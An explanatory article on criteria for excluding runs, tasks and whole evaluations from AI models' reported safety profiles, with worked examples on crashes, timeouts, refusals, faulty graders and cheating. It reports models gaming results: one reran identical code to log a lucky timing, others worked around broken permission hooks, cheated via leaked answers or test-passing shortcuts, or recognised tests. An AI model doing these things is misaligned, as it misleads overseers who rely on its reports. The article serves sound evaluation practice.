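# Criteria for excluding evaluation results from a model's reported safety profile

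## What counts as excluding an evaluation result

AI developers and outside evaluators test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Grok, for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour. They check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether it lies, sabotages work or goes along with harmful requests. When developers release a model, they publish the results, mostly as rates, and draw conclusions about risk from them. Sometimes somebody decides to leave a result out of the published rates, for example because a run crashed, an answer key was wrong, the model found the answers online, or one batch contradicted the others.

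Excluding a result means removing it from both the count of outcomes and the total that count is divided by. There are few settled rules for doing this, as for much of AI testing. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

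### From runs to a rate

An evaluation consists of tasks, each a question or problem with a stated criterion of success, such as a multiple-choice question on virology or a server to break into. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. The transcript of a run records what the model received, what it wrote and which tools it called. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, a second language model with a written rubric, or a person, then scores the run. The model's account in the transcript can differ from what it achieved. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes that a flight is booked when the airline's database may contain no reservation.

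Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task and calculate the fraction of runs in which the model succeeds. A model that solves a task in three runs out of ten has a success rate of 30%. NIST notes that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure for many tasks, which is the proportion of correct outputs over all the items.

Excluding a result affects other summaries of the same runs differently. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. A model with a 75% success rate has a pass^3 of only about 42%. If evaluators run a task five times and one run fails, the success rate is 80% and pass^5 is zero. Replacing the failed run with a successful one raises the success rate to 100% and pass^5 to one. Pass@k is sensitive to losing a success instead. If a model solves a hacking challenge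 once in ten attempts, that run is the only evidence that it can.

A capability evaluation tests the limit of what a model can do, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Both produce rates in the same form, so readers can easily forget that the two should be interpreted in opposite ways.

### The safety profile and the safety case

A model's safety profile is the set of safety-relevant results that its developer reports, together with the conclusions drawn from them. xAI uses the phrase this way in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). For conduct, xAI reported that the model complied with almost none of the harmful chat requests it received, and that its violation rate was 30% on AgentHarm, a set of explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. The model also lied on 27% of the questions in MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts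 its own beliefs under pressure. For capability, xAI reported that the model solved 53% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, a public set. xAI judged that this did not exceed the current frontier and concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk.

A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added it to their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the simplest version for a current AI model, an inability argument, which holds that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument relies on a set of red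 lines, each a level of dangerous capability, and on evidence that the model stays below every one.

The evidence for a safety case comes from the safety profile, so a change in a reported rate can change the conclusion. If a developer sets a red line at 35% for an evaluation, a score of 30% supports the safety case and a score of 37.5% defeats it. Excluding two runs can make that difference, as the worked example below shows.

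Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers rely too heavily on such scores. Aerospace engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a single exclusion would matter less in a well-built safety case than in an argument that rests mainly on test results. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* adds that developers usually do not explain why results that often look strong should indicate safety. If nobody has said how high a score would be too high, an outsider cannot judge whether an omitted result would have changed the conclusion.

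### One set of ten runs, treated four ways

In a hypothetical capability evaluation, a model attempts a hacking challenge ten times. The grader records three successes and seven failures. In two of the seven failures, the connection dropped just as the model submitted its answer, and the transcripts show that both answers were correct. The evaluators can keep the two runs with a caveat, exclude them, replace them with new runs, or rescore them.

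| Treatment of the two runs | Successes | Total | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as failures, with a caveat | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Exclude | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Rerun, and one of the two new runs succeeds | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Rescore as successes | 5 | 10 | 50% |

The same ten transcripts can thus yield figures from 30% to 50% without any falsification. In this example, rescoring is the most justified option because the transcripts show clearly what the model did. If the connection had dropped at the start of each run, there would be nothing to rescore, and only the other three options would remain.

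Rescoring does not change the total number of results counted. Anthropic rescored Cybench results for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview after finding that its graders had marked successful submissions as incorrect. The company warned that the new figures might not match those it had published before.

A rerun replaces the old result with a new sample. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine states and the European Union, asks evaluators who find a fault to document it, assess whether it warrants rerunning the affected parts, and record what they did. This matters because anyone who can repeat a measurement until they like the result can choose its value. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview did this while optimising code for a user. It ran about 160 further experiments, rerunning identical code in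 search of a lucky timing, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

Keeping a result with a caveat leaves the count and the total unchanged and lets readers see what was wrong. Under the International Network's guidance, for example, if a model voices evaluation awareness (recognition that it is being tested), evaluators should report that alongside the result and discuss how it affects validity. But a caveat can also leave a result with almost no weight. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, a variant without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, meaning that high scores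 no longer distinguish between models. The use of simulated targets was a known weakness before anyone saw a score, but saturation can be detected only from the scores, so that reason is harder to separate from the result it discounts.

The formula for a score can determine how doubtful results are counted. On MASK, xAI counted a lie only when the model held a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it, then divided the number of lies by the total number of questions. Questions on which the model had no consistent belief therefore stay in the total and lower the dishonesty rate. xAI did not publish how many there were. If they made up a fifth of the set, excluding them would raise the dishonesty rate from 27% to about 34%.

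### Runs, tasks, batches and whole evaluations

Exclusion happens at four levels, and it becomes harder to notice as the excluded unit grows.

The smallest unit that can be excluded is a single run. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that the company checked all transcripts for tool faults, environment faults, refusals and cheating, and left the runs that failed these checks out of the final scores. The task stays in the evaluation but is scored on fewer runs.

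Dropping a task from an evaluation removes every model's runs on it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which tests how an agent serves an airline's simulated customers, because they found errors in them. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the agents had scored under 2% on the dropped tasks, so the rise came almost entirely from removing tasks with near-zero scores.

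Tasks can also be missing from a reported score because nobody ran them. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges, citing infrastructure constraints, and the model solved every one in all ten runs. A task without runs has no result to exclude, but leaving it out still shrinks the denominator. If the model had failed all five missing challenges, its rate would have been 87.5% instead of 100%. The gap mattered little here because Anthropic already considered the benchmark too easy to be informative.

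A batch is a group of runs with something in common, such as a date, a language, a prompt format or the company that hosted the model. A hosting problem can spoil a whole batch. The International Network's guidance warns that a provider may serve a degraded model because of a software bug or compressed weights, and it advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large gaps. It also recommends labelling logs as debugging, development or final runs. An evaluator who relabels a disappointing final batch as debugging has excluded it, even though it won't appear in any list of exclusions. The guidance also suggests reserving 70 to 80% of the items for trying out prompts and settings, and reporting only on the remainder. Leaving out the results from this tuning set doesn't count as exclusion if the evaluators fixed the split in advance.

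Finally, a developer can leave out a whole evaluation. Grok 4.20 runs either as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI reported no MASK result for the multi-agent mode because the test overrides instructions that the subagents need. xAI also left the multi-agent entries blank for AgentHarm and for AgentDojo, a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data. For these it said only generally that it tested in single-agent mode unless otherwise stated. xAI offers the multi-agent mode to users, but readers can at least see that these results are missing because xAI kept the column. If a developer omits the row as well, readers can't tell from the report that an evaluation is missing, whereas they can detect a missing run if the total is eight when it should be ten.

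### Which direction reassures

A low score on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities is reassuring because a model that failed to break into a server, for example, probably could not help a criminal do so. A low rate of bad conduct in a propensity evaluation is also reassuring. An exclusion is cautious if it makes the model look more dangerous and lenient if it makes the model look safer. The same exclusion rule can be either.

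Suppose a rule excludes every run in which a tool malfunctioned. If tools malfunction in two of the ten runs in a capability evaluation, and the model succeeds in three of the other eight, the rule removes two failures and raises the success rate from 30% to 37.5%. This change is in the cautious direction because it makes the model appear more capable.

In a propensity evaluation, a model might misbehave in three of ten runs, twice by working around a broken permission check. The rule would exclude those two runs, lowering the misconduct rate from 30% to 12.5%. Similar behaviour occurs outside evaluations. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission hooks, the checks that should stop an agent from taking unauthorised actions. Such a fault is a nuisance in a capability test, but in a propensity test it may have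 created the situation in which the model's conduct was worth observing.

Refusals raise the same problem. A model that declines to answer a question about weapons passes a test of harmful requests, but a capability evaluation may grade the same refusal as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the ways scores understate what a model can do.

### Two opposite errors

Keeping invalid results misleads readers. Half of τ-Bench Airline measured flaws in the test more than the agents' skill, and Anthropic's old grading errors on Cybench made successful attacks look like failures, which understated the models' hacking ability. Dropping valid results because they are unwelcome is also misleading. Readers may not be able to tell whether the dropped results were invalid or just unwelcome, since either way they see a smaller total and a plausible reason.

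They are also hard for the evaluator to tell apart, because evaluators tend to look for faults where a score surprises them. Anthropic's guide advises that a 0% pass rate over many runs usually means a broken task. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that fewer than 5% of runs had solved. Both are sensible ways to use limited time, but they are better at finding faults that depress a score than faults that inflate it. Checking every run with a maximum score, as described in *Reward Hacking*, has the opposite bias. An evaluator who searches one end of the results harder than the other can therefore shift the rate even if every exclusion is justified.

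Whether a run is valid can also depend on what it is used to measure. In a flight-booking task from a later version of τ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure. That score is wrong as a measure of skill, and there is a good argument for changing it or excluding the run. However, anyone assessing the model's conduct would want to know that it had found a way around a written policy, and excluding the run would remove that fact from the record.

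## Failed runs, refusals and faulty tasks

A run can fail without revealing anything about the model. If the server that a hacking challenge depends on never starts, the grader records a failure regardless of which model is being tested. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the test setup or the model determined the outcome of each doubtful run. They can exclude or repeat runs decided by the setup, but runs decided by the model belong in the total, even if they look odd.

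In *ETA*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) give a precise version of this test for a system they built, in which a language model controls a robot arm. A run is invalid if the simulated environment fails to start, the task or its starting conditions are not the intended ones, or a service the robot needs is down. It is also invalid if the component under study did not load, part of the record is missing, or a setting that should have stayed fixed has changed. An engineer can check all of these without knowing whether the robot succeeded, so the list is hard to use as an excuse for removing unwelcome results.

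Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, apply a similar test to personal assistants that send emails and buy things for a user. They ran 294 tasks three times on each of six systems, in a simulated world of businesses and people. Their completion score is the share of errands that the assistant finished. Their trust score is the share of runs on tasks with a trap in which the assistant avoided the trap. In one such task, for example, an outsider asks the assistant to email a company that the user never mentioned. The researchers work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, one of the six systems, so they had a commercial interest in what they excluded. But they published their exclusion rules with counts, so readers can check how much the exclusions mattered.

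### Crashes

A model can cause a crash that looks like a clear setup failure. For example, an agent that can run commands may fill the disk or shut down a process that the test needs. Evaluators have to trace the cause before they exclude the run, because an agent that breaks its own working environment has failed at the task, and in a propensity evaluation that behavior may be the most interesting result.

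In the consumer-agents study, some email tasks present a trap only after the assistant has written to somebody. In five runs the assistant never wrote, so the trap never appeared. Olieslagers and colleagues did not treat this as a fault in the environment. Where the task measured completion, they counted the errand as unfinished, because the assistant could have written and did not. They did not score trust, because there had been no trap to avoid. A run can therefore be valid for one score and invalid for another, and evaluators who discard the whole run lose the valid score.

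It also matters whether misconduct happened before or after the run failed. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger and the sandbox crashes a minute later, evaluators cannot tell whether the agent would have finished its task. But the crash did not cause the leak, so the leak should still be counted as misconduct.

Even when the model doesn't cause the crashes, longer attempts are more likely to crash. If every hour of running carries a 5% risk of a crash, a one-hour attempt crashes 5% of the time and an eight-hour attempt about 34% of the time. Excluding crashed runs, or rerunning them until they finish, therefore overrepresents short attempts in the results. This lowers the score if successes take longer than failures, and raises it if they take less time.

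Software makes it easy to drop such runs in bulk. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a line of example code that keeps only the transcripts with the status "complete". That is sensible preparation for studying transcripts. Anyone who applied the same filter before calculating a success rate would have to check what the label covers, particularly whether it excludes runs that reached a limit.

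### Running out of time, steps or tokens

Evaluators usually set a limit on each run. Chen and colleagues gave one version of their robot system 5,400 seconds per attempt. Others limit the number of tool calls or the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, a run counts as a failure and stays in the total if the system reaches its limit while the environment is working properly.

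Timeouts count as failures because this robot's success rate is defined as the share of runs in which it succeeds within 90 minutes. A run in which it spends all 90 minutes failing to grasp a bowl is therefore a failure. Slowness, repetition and wasted steps are properties of the system under test. If a model succeeds in four runs out of ten, gives wrong answers in three and runs out of time in three, its success rate is 40%. Excluding the three timeouts would raise it to 57%, but that is the success rate among attempts the model managed to finish, and a user cannot know in advance which attempts those will be.

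A timeout can still come from the setup. If an overloaded host takes twice as long to return each response, the model gets half as many steps in the same time. Evaluators can detect this by comparing response times across runs. If they find it, they have grounds for a rerun.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, a tight token limit can hide what a model is able to do, and excluding runs doesn't solve this. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of multi-step cyberattacks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million. Dubois and colleagues allowed 2.5 million tokens per run in their own example evaluation, and an attacker with money could use more. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the limit's effect on the score's validity depends on what the score is presented as measuring. If it is presented as a measure of general ability to carry out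 cyberattacks, a limit that cuts runs short makes it wrong. If it is presented only as a measure of one model with given tools and a given token limit, it is right but may not hold elsewhere. In either case, evaluators can rerun the whole evaluation with a higher limit or state the limit next to the score. Chen and colleagues also require a separate count of runs that exhausted their resources, so that readers can see how much a larger allowance might change the result.

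### The wrong model, or a degraded one

Evaluators sometimes test a different model from the one they name. Olieslagers and colleagues accessed GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the models they tested, through a service that can pass requests to several hosting companies, which may run the same model in different ways. They chose one host as the standard and repeated every run that another host had handled, even in part. This led to 53 reruns, compared with a total of 882 runs for that model.

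If another host was also involved in the rerun, they allowed up to two more attempts. They counted the first attempt that the chosen host handled alone, and if none qualified, the third would have counted regardless. Every case was settled by the second attempt. They kept a record of each original run next to its replacement, and found that dropping all the runs that involved another host changed none of their main comparisons. The rule's strongest feature is that it relies on the routing record, which shows which host answered, so a success on the wrong host is replaced just as a failure would be.

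Hosted models can change without notice under the same name. Chen and colleagues ask evaluators to record the model's identifier and, for a hosted model that may change, the period during which they sent their requests. When Chen and colleagues run a system with and without a new component on the same task from the same starting position, they discard both runs if a fault may have affected either. Keeping only one run would leave one side of the comparison with a task that the other side lacks.

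### Mistakes by a simulated user

Many evaluations of agents use a second language model to play the customer or user, and this model makes mistakes. It may approve a purchase that it was instructed to refuse, and the agent then looks reckless for obeying. Olieslagers and colleagues read all 1,910 exchanges with their simulated user and judged about 210 of its decisions (11%) to be wrong.

They excluded far fewer runs than that. They excluded a run because of a wrong answer only if the answer could have changed a criterion that the run had failed, and only from the score to which that criterion belonged. If the assistant acted before the wrong answer arrived, the action counted. These rules removed 32 runs from at least one score. The table shows the counts for each system, out of 882 runs. The three named models ran with only basic instructions. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, and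 guardrails are checks that can stop an action before it takes effect.

| System | Excluded for a simulated user's mistake | Unmeasured, mostly because graders disagreed | Rerun because of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Fo without guardrails | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 22 | 53 |
| OpenClaw | 9 | 8 | 0 |

A weakness of the rule on simulated users is that it applies only to criteria that a run failed. If a simulated user's mistake helped an assistant pass, the run was not excluded for it, so the rule could remove failures but never successes. When the researchers instead excluded no runs for simulated-user mistakes, no system's completion or trust rate moved by more than 0.8 percentage points. When they dropped every run in which the simulated user made any mistake, whether the assistant had passed or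 failed, no rate moved by more than 2 points, and the systems kept their ranks.

Two points is small compared with Fo's lead in trust over the three basic models, which ranged from 20 to 36 points. It matters more for completion, where Fo led Claude Opus 5.5 by only about 6 points and the 95% interval for the difference already included zero.

Disagreement between graders removed more runs than the simulated user did. On the email tasks, two language models from different families graded each criterion, and if they disagreed, the researchers left the run unmeasured and did not repeat it. This is harder to justify by the setup-or-model test, because graders probably disagree most often where the assistant's conduct was borderline, and the missing runs may therefore differ from the rest. The 60 trap tasks should have produced 180 results for Fo, but the researchers had only 172, including ten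 violations. Even if all eight missing runs had been violations, Fo's trust rate would have been 90% instead of 94%.

### How to rerun without shopping for a result

A rerun is fair only if the decision to rerun depends on what caused the fault, not on the outcome of the run. Rerunning failures can raise scores substantially. Chen and colleagues let each model attempt 130 robot tasks from up to five starting positions, stopping at the first success. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92 tasks (71%) at the first attempt and 117 (90%) within five. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, solved 21 (16%) at the first attempt and 62 (48%) within five. The researchers report these openly as pass@1 and pass@5, but an evaluator who blamed each early failure on a glitch and tried again would report the higher figures as single-attempt results.

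In the consumer-agents study, each rerun used a clean account and replaced the same repeat of the same task on the same system, so it could not add to the total. A cap on attempts, as in the rule on hosts, prevents endless retries. Keeping the original run lets others check whether the fault was real. Chen and colleagues also want evaluators to fix the exclusion rules and the total before seeing any results. If the main figure covers every run they launched, a run later found to be faulty stays in it, and a second figure without that run serves only as a diagnostic.

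Evaluators must also look for faults in successful runs. If they read only the transcripts of failed runs, every fault they find will be in a failed run, and every rerun could turn a failure into a success.

### Refusals

A run that ends in a refusal is valid under the setup-or-model test, because the environment worked and the model determined the outcome by declining. But the run is poor evidence of what the model can do, because the model did not attempt the task.

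Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times, with no limit on clock time, actions or submitted answers. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that some agents had refused to perform key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", and others had stopped halfway.

The researchers first tried to count these cases by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. They then wrote a rubric for a language model, with four categories. In the mildest, the agent earnestly tries to solve the task. In a partial refusal, it objects but makes real progress anyway. In an indirect refusal, it avoids the task without saying so, and in a critical refusal, it persistently declines and never attempts the task. The automatic classification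 matched the human label on 99% of 400 labelled samples. A researcher on the project supplied those labels, so the figure measures agreement with that researcher's judgement, which others might not share.

The review also found agents that gave up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of indirect refusal to include abandoning a task as unsolvable. This choice is debatable because such a transcript could come from a model that was unwilling to continue, one that was unable to solve the task, or one that had correctly noticed a fault. Evaluators can check for a fault by running a known solution in the same environment. If it works, the environment was fine, but they still have to decide whether the model was unwilling or unable.

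If a model attempts a challenge ten times, succeeds in three runs, fails in three despite real effort and refuses in four, scoring the refusals as failures gives a success rate of 30%. Excluding them gives 50%, which is a better estimate of capability only if the model would have done equally well in the runs it refused. It might have done better in those runs, since an agent that stops because the next step is too dangerous may have reached that step only because its attack was going well.

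Measuring the capability again is more informative. Dubois and colleagues suggest using the classifier to find refused runs, then retrying them with more effort to elicit the capability. A developer can go further and test a variant of the model without safeguards, as Anthropic did for harmful manipulation. Retrying refused runs is similar to the retries criticised above, but here it reflects the threat, because an attacker can rephrase a request as often as they like. If one success in several attempts counts as a pass, the results should be labelled pass@k.

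The four original refusals should stay on record as a refusal rate of 40%, because they are evidence about safeguards. They cannot support an argument that the model is unable to do the tasks, because it did not attempt them. If a developer scores refusals as failures and cites the low score as proof of inability, one new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, could show that safeguards rather than a lack of skill kept the score low.

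Refusals can also make a model look safer than it is in a propensity evaluation, because an assistant that declines everything never misbehaves. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore pair each trap with a control in which one detail is changed so that acting is right. Fo went ahead in 91% of the control runs and the three basic models in 94% to 95%. Fo held back slightly more often, but the difference is far too small to explain its higher trust rate.

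### Faulty tasks and graders

A faulty task affects every model that attempts it. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench Airline and removed 25 of its 50 tasks, which nearly doubled the average score. Their review shows how evaluators can identify faulty tasks and how uncertain those judgments are.

The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which the more capable agents failed relatively more often. The second pattern can point to a faulty task because a better agent is more likely to follow the written policy, and it will fail if the answer key contradicts that policy. They then gave failed transcripts to two language models with a five-step procedure. The models checked that the benchmark had recorded a failure, that the agent had complied with the policy, and that it had reasonably met the user's requests. If so, they looked for a fault in the task, such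 as an answer key that conflicted with the policy or the database, or instructions that allowed several readings. They reported a faulty task only if such a fault best explained the failure. The researchers then checked each question by hand. The faults included a tool that changed the price of a cabin upgrade without changing the cabin, and a reservation whose date had already passed.

Other reviewers produced different lists. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Both models found over 90% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had identified, but they also flagged many others. Between 15 and 26 tasks remain, depending on which list an evaluator accepts, and the rise in the average score is the result for only one of the four lists.

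The evaluators could also have repaired the faulty tasks instead of excluding them. In two tasks, the grader rejected correct actions, and in nine, the answer key broke the airline's policy. The evaluators could in principle correct the grader or key and rescore the existing transcripts for all eleven. Most of the other tasks need new runs, because the agent might have behaved differently if it had received correct data or a clear request. Repair takes longer than exclusion, but it preserves the range of situations that the designers wanted to cover.

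Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so measuring progress over time requires rerunning older models on the corrected set.

Grading can be wrong even when the tasks are sound. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by the evaluation organisation METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, overly strict margins for numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Rescoring the models' saved answers fixes both errors.

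Formatting errors are a borderline case. In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) gave models complete mystery stories and asked them to name the key sentences and the culprits in a fixed, machine-readable format. For the first story, only 22 of 30 responses followed the format throughout. Seven wrapped a correct structure in other text, and one was malformed but still showed the model's selections. Zou and Xu scored all 30, but a strict program would have rejected eight, more than a quarter. Because the models made these errors themselves, the runs stay in the total under the setup-or-model test. Counting them as failures makes sense only if the evaluation is meant to measure whether models follow formatting instructions. A test of detective work, or of knowledge about weapons, should score any answer that is legible.

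### Checking only the results that look wrong

All of these audits share a risk. People look for faults where a result surprises them, and faults on the other side go unnoticed.

One example is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. Among the other 362 problems, which models solved more often, the more likely fault is a test that accepts a wrong solution, and an audit of failures can find few of those. OpenAI also reported that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, but its figure for faulty tests covers only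 tests that made scores too low.

Passes are also worth examining. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests of SWE-bench, the benchmark family that includes this set. Maintainers also care about style and upkeep, so half overestimates the share of wrong solutions, but it is high enough to justify a check.

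Kirgis and colleagues' own procedure has the same limitation. Its first step tells the language model to stop if the run did not fail, but some of the faults they found could produce false successes. For example, when the answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbade, an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

In a capability evaluation, reading only the failed transcripts pushes the corrected score upwards. For dangerous capabilities, this error is on the cautious side, but the score is still wrong. In a propensity evaluation, reviewers usually read the alarming transcripts, because there are few of them and a false accusation is embarrassing. This biases the corrected result in the model's favour.

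Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 runs. An automatic grader catches 40 of these, misses ten and raises 30 false alarms, so the measured rate is 7%. Reviewers who read only the 70 flagged transcripts will correctly clear the 30 false alarms and report 4%. The true rate is 5%, so their corrections turn an overestimate into an underestimate.

Olieslagers and colleagues read all 239 violations that their graders flagged on the trap tasks across the six systems, and attributed 15 to grader error. They also report five violations that the graders had missed. Correcting both kinds of error gives a total of 229. Correcting only the false alarms would have given 224, a small bias. How to treat disputed cases matters more. The researchers classed two of the ten violations flagged for Fo, their own product, as grader errors and the other eight as harms that a careful reader could dispute. Counting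 only clear harms would have given Fo a perfect trust rate. They kept all ten violations in the headline figure and reported the classification separately.

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts of passes, failures, runs that scored just above or below the threshold, and successes reached in suspiciously few steps, which may mean the model cheated. When a grader only flags positive cases, they advise reviewing some of the runs it did not flag. They also prefer reviewers who know neither the grader's verdict nor the result the researchers expect. Finding missed cases takes considerable effort because they are rare. In the example above, the grader did not flag 930 runs, ten of which contained misconduct. Reviewers who read a random 93 of those runs would expect to find one case and would often find none.

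### When to retire a whole evaluation

Excluding faulty tasks works as long as the faults are identifiable and enough sound tasks remain. τ-Bench Airline has 25 tasks left, which is close to too few. Each task accounts for 4 percentage points of the score, and a score of 40% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the evaluation can distinguish a strong agent from a weak one but not two similar agents. The remaining tasks may also measure a narrower skill under the same name if the faulty ones were mostly about cancellations.

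Evaluators are justified in retiring an evaluation when they cannot isolate the fault. For example, a grader that nobody can repair affects every task. Exposure to the tasks in training is a similar problem, because evaluators cannot tell from a correct answer whether the model worked it out or remembered it. OpenAI cited both faulty tests and exposure when it said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Retiring an evaluation is also justified when it measures something other than what it is named for, even if every task and grader works as designed.

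A fault in an evaluation should count against old results as well as new ones. If a developer retires an evaluation because its grader is unreliable, the reassuring scores that earlier models received from that grader are unreliable too. A developer that retires the evaluation only after a model first crosses a red line, but continues to cite the earlier scores, is excluding an unfavorable result and calling it a retirement. Publishing the last scores with a description of the fault would let others judge whether the retirement was justified.

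Saturation is a weaker reason to exclude a result. A saturated evaluation can no longer rank models, so a company may reasonably stop using it to compare its latest model with a rival's. But a safety evaluation tests whether a model stays below a level of danger, and a perfect score still answers that question. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, which showed that the model could do everything in the test, though not how much further its abilities went. A developer that drops a saturated test needs a harder one, and until that exists, the old result is still evidence against any claim that the model lacks the skill.

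A perfect safety score may reflect too few runs. In the consumer-agents study, two tasks tested whether an assistant would follow instructions planted by a stranger. Five of the six systems never did in six runs each. The researchers calculated that a system with that record could still have a true violation rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence, and estimated that lowering that limit to about 1% would take 300 runs without a violation. Evaluators who see perfect scores like these should add runs before they consider retiring the tasks.

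## Runs in which the model cheated or recognised the test

A model that passes a task by finding the answer key has not shown the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. The setup-or-model test doesn't settle how to treat such a run, because nothing was wrong with the setup. The same problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested and then behaves well. Evaluators can't accept either result as it stands, but if they delete the run, they lose evidence about the model.

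### What counts as cheating

NIST's *Background*, the opening page of a 2025 series by the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts any solution the evaluator did not intend as cheating, even if the prompt did not forbid it and the model did not understand that it was unwelcome. A score obtained this way may not predict how the model performs outside the test. It also makes comparisons unfair, since a model that keeps to the spirit of its instructions can score lower than one that takes shortcuts.

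CAISI searched its evaluation logs and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that it would not have in the real situation, for example by finding a published answer online. Memorising answers in training is a separate problem and needs its own screening. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. A language model flagged the cases and people checked the successful ones, but the model may have missed some.

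Other evaluators have found much higher rates of cheating. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If that pattern holds, the way evaluators treat cheating will have the largest effect on the scores of the most capable models, whose dangerous capabilities they most need to measure.

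Evaluators are sometimes partly to blame when a model cheats. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* found that the instructions in CAISI's own tests did not forbid models from looking up Cybench answers online. The prompt for another set of hacking tasks banned looking up any additional information, although CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download and inspect the target's source code. Defining cheating by the evaluator's intent lets evaluators correct a capability score without first determining what the model understood. That definition is too broad for judging the model's conduct, because it covers shortcuts that no instruction ruled out.

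### Pass, fail or discard

Suppose a model makes 100 runs in a capability evaluation and passes 40, 15 of them by cheating. If the evaluators count the cheating runs as passes, the success rate is 40%. If they count them as failures, it is 25%. If they discard them, 25 passes remain out of 85 runs, which gives 29.4%.

Each figure rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done in those 15 runs if the shortcut had been closed. For the 40% figure, the assumption is that it would have passed all of them honestly. For the 25% figure, it is that the model would have passed none, and for the 29.4% figure, that it would have passed at the same rate as in the other 85 runs. The evaluators did not observe what the model would have done, and the score doesn't show whether it cheated because it couldn't solve the task or because cheating was quicker.

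Scoring cheating runs as failures never gives a higher simple success rate than excluding them or counting them as passes. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the lowest rate is also the most reassuring. The model in this example scores 25% when cheating runs count as failures, and would cross a red line of 35% only if they counted as passes. A developer that reports only the 25% figure has made the lenient choice, even if it was following a standard rule.

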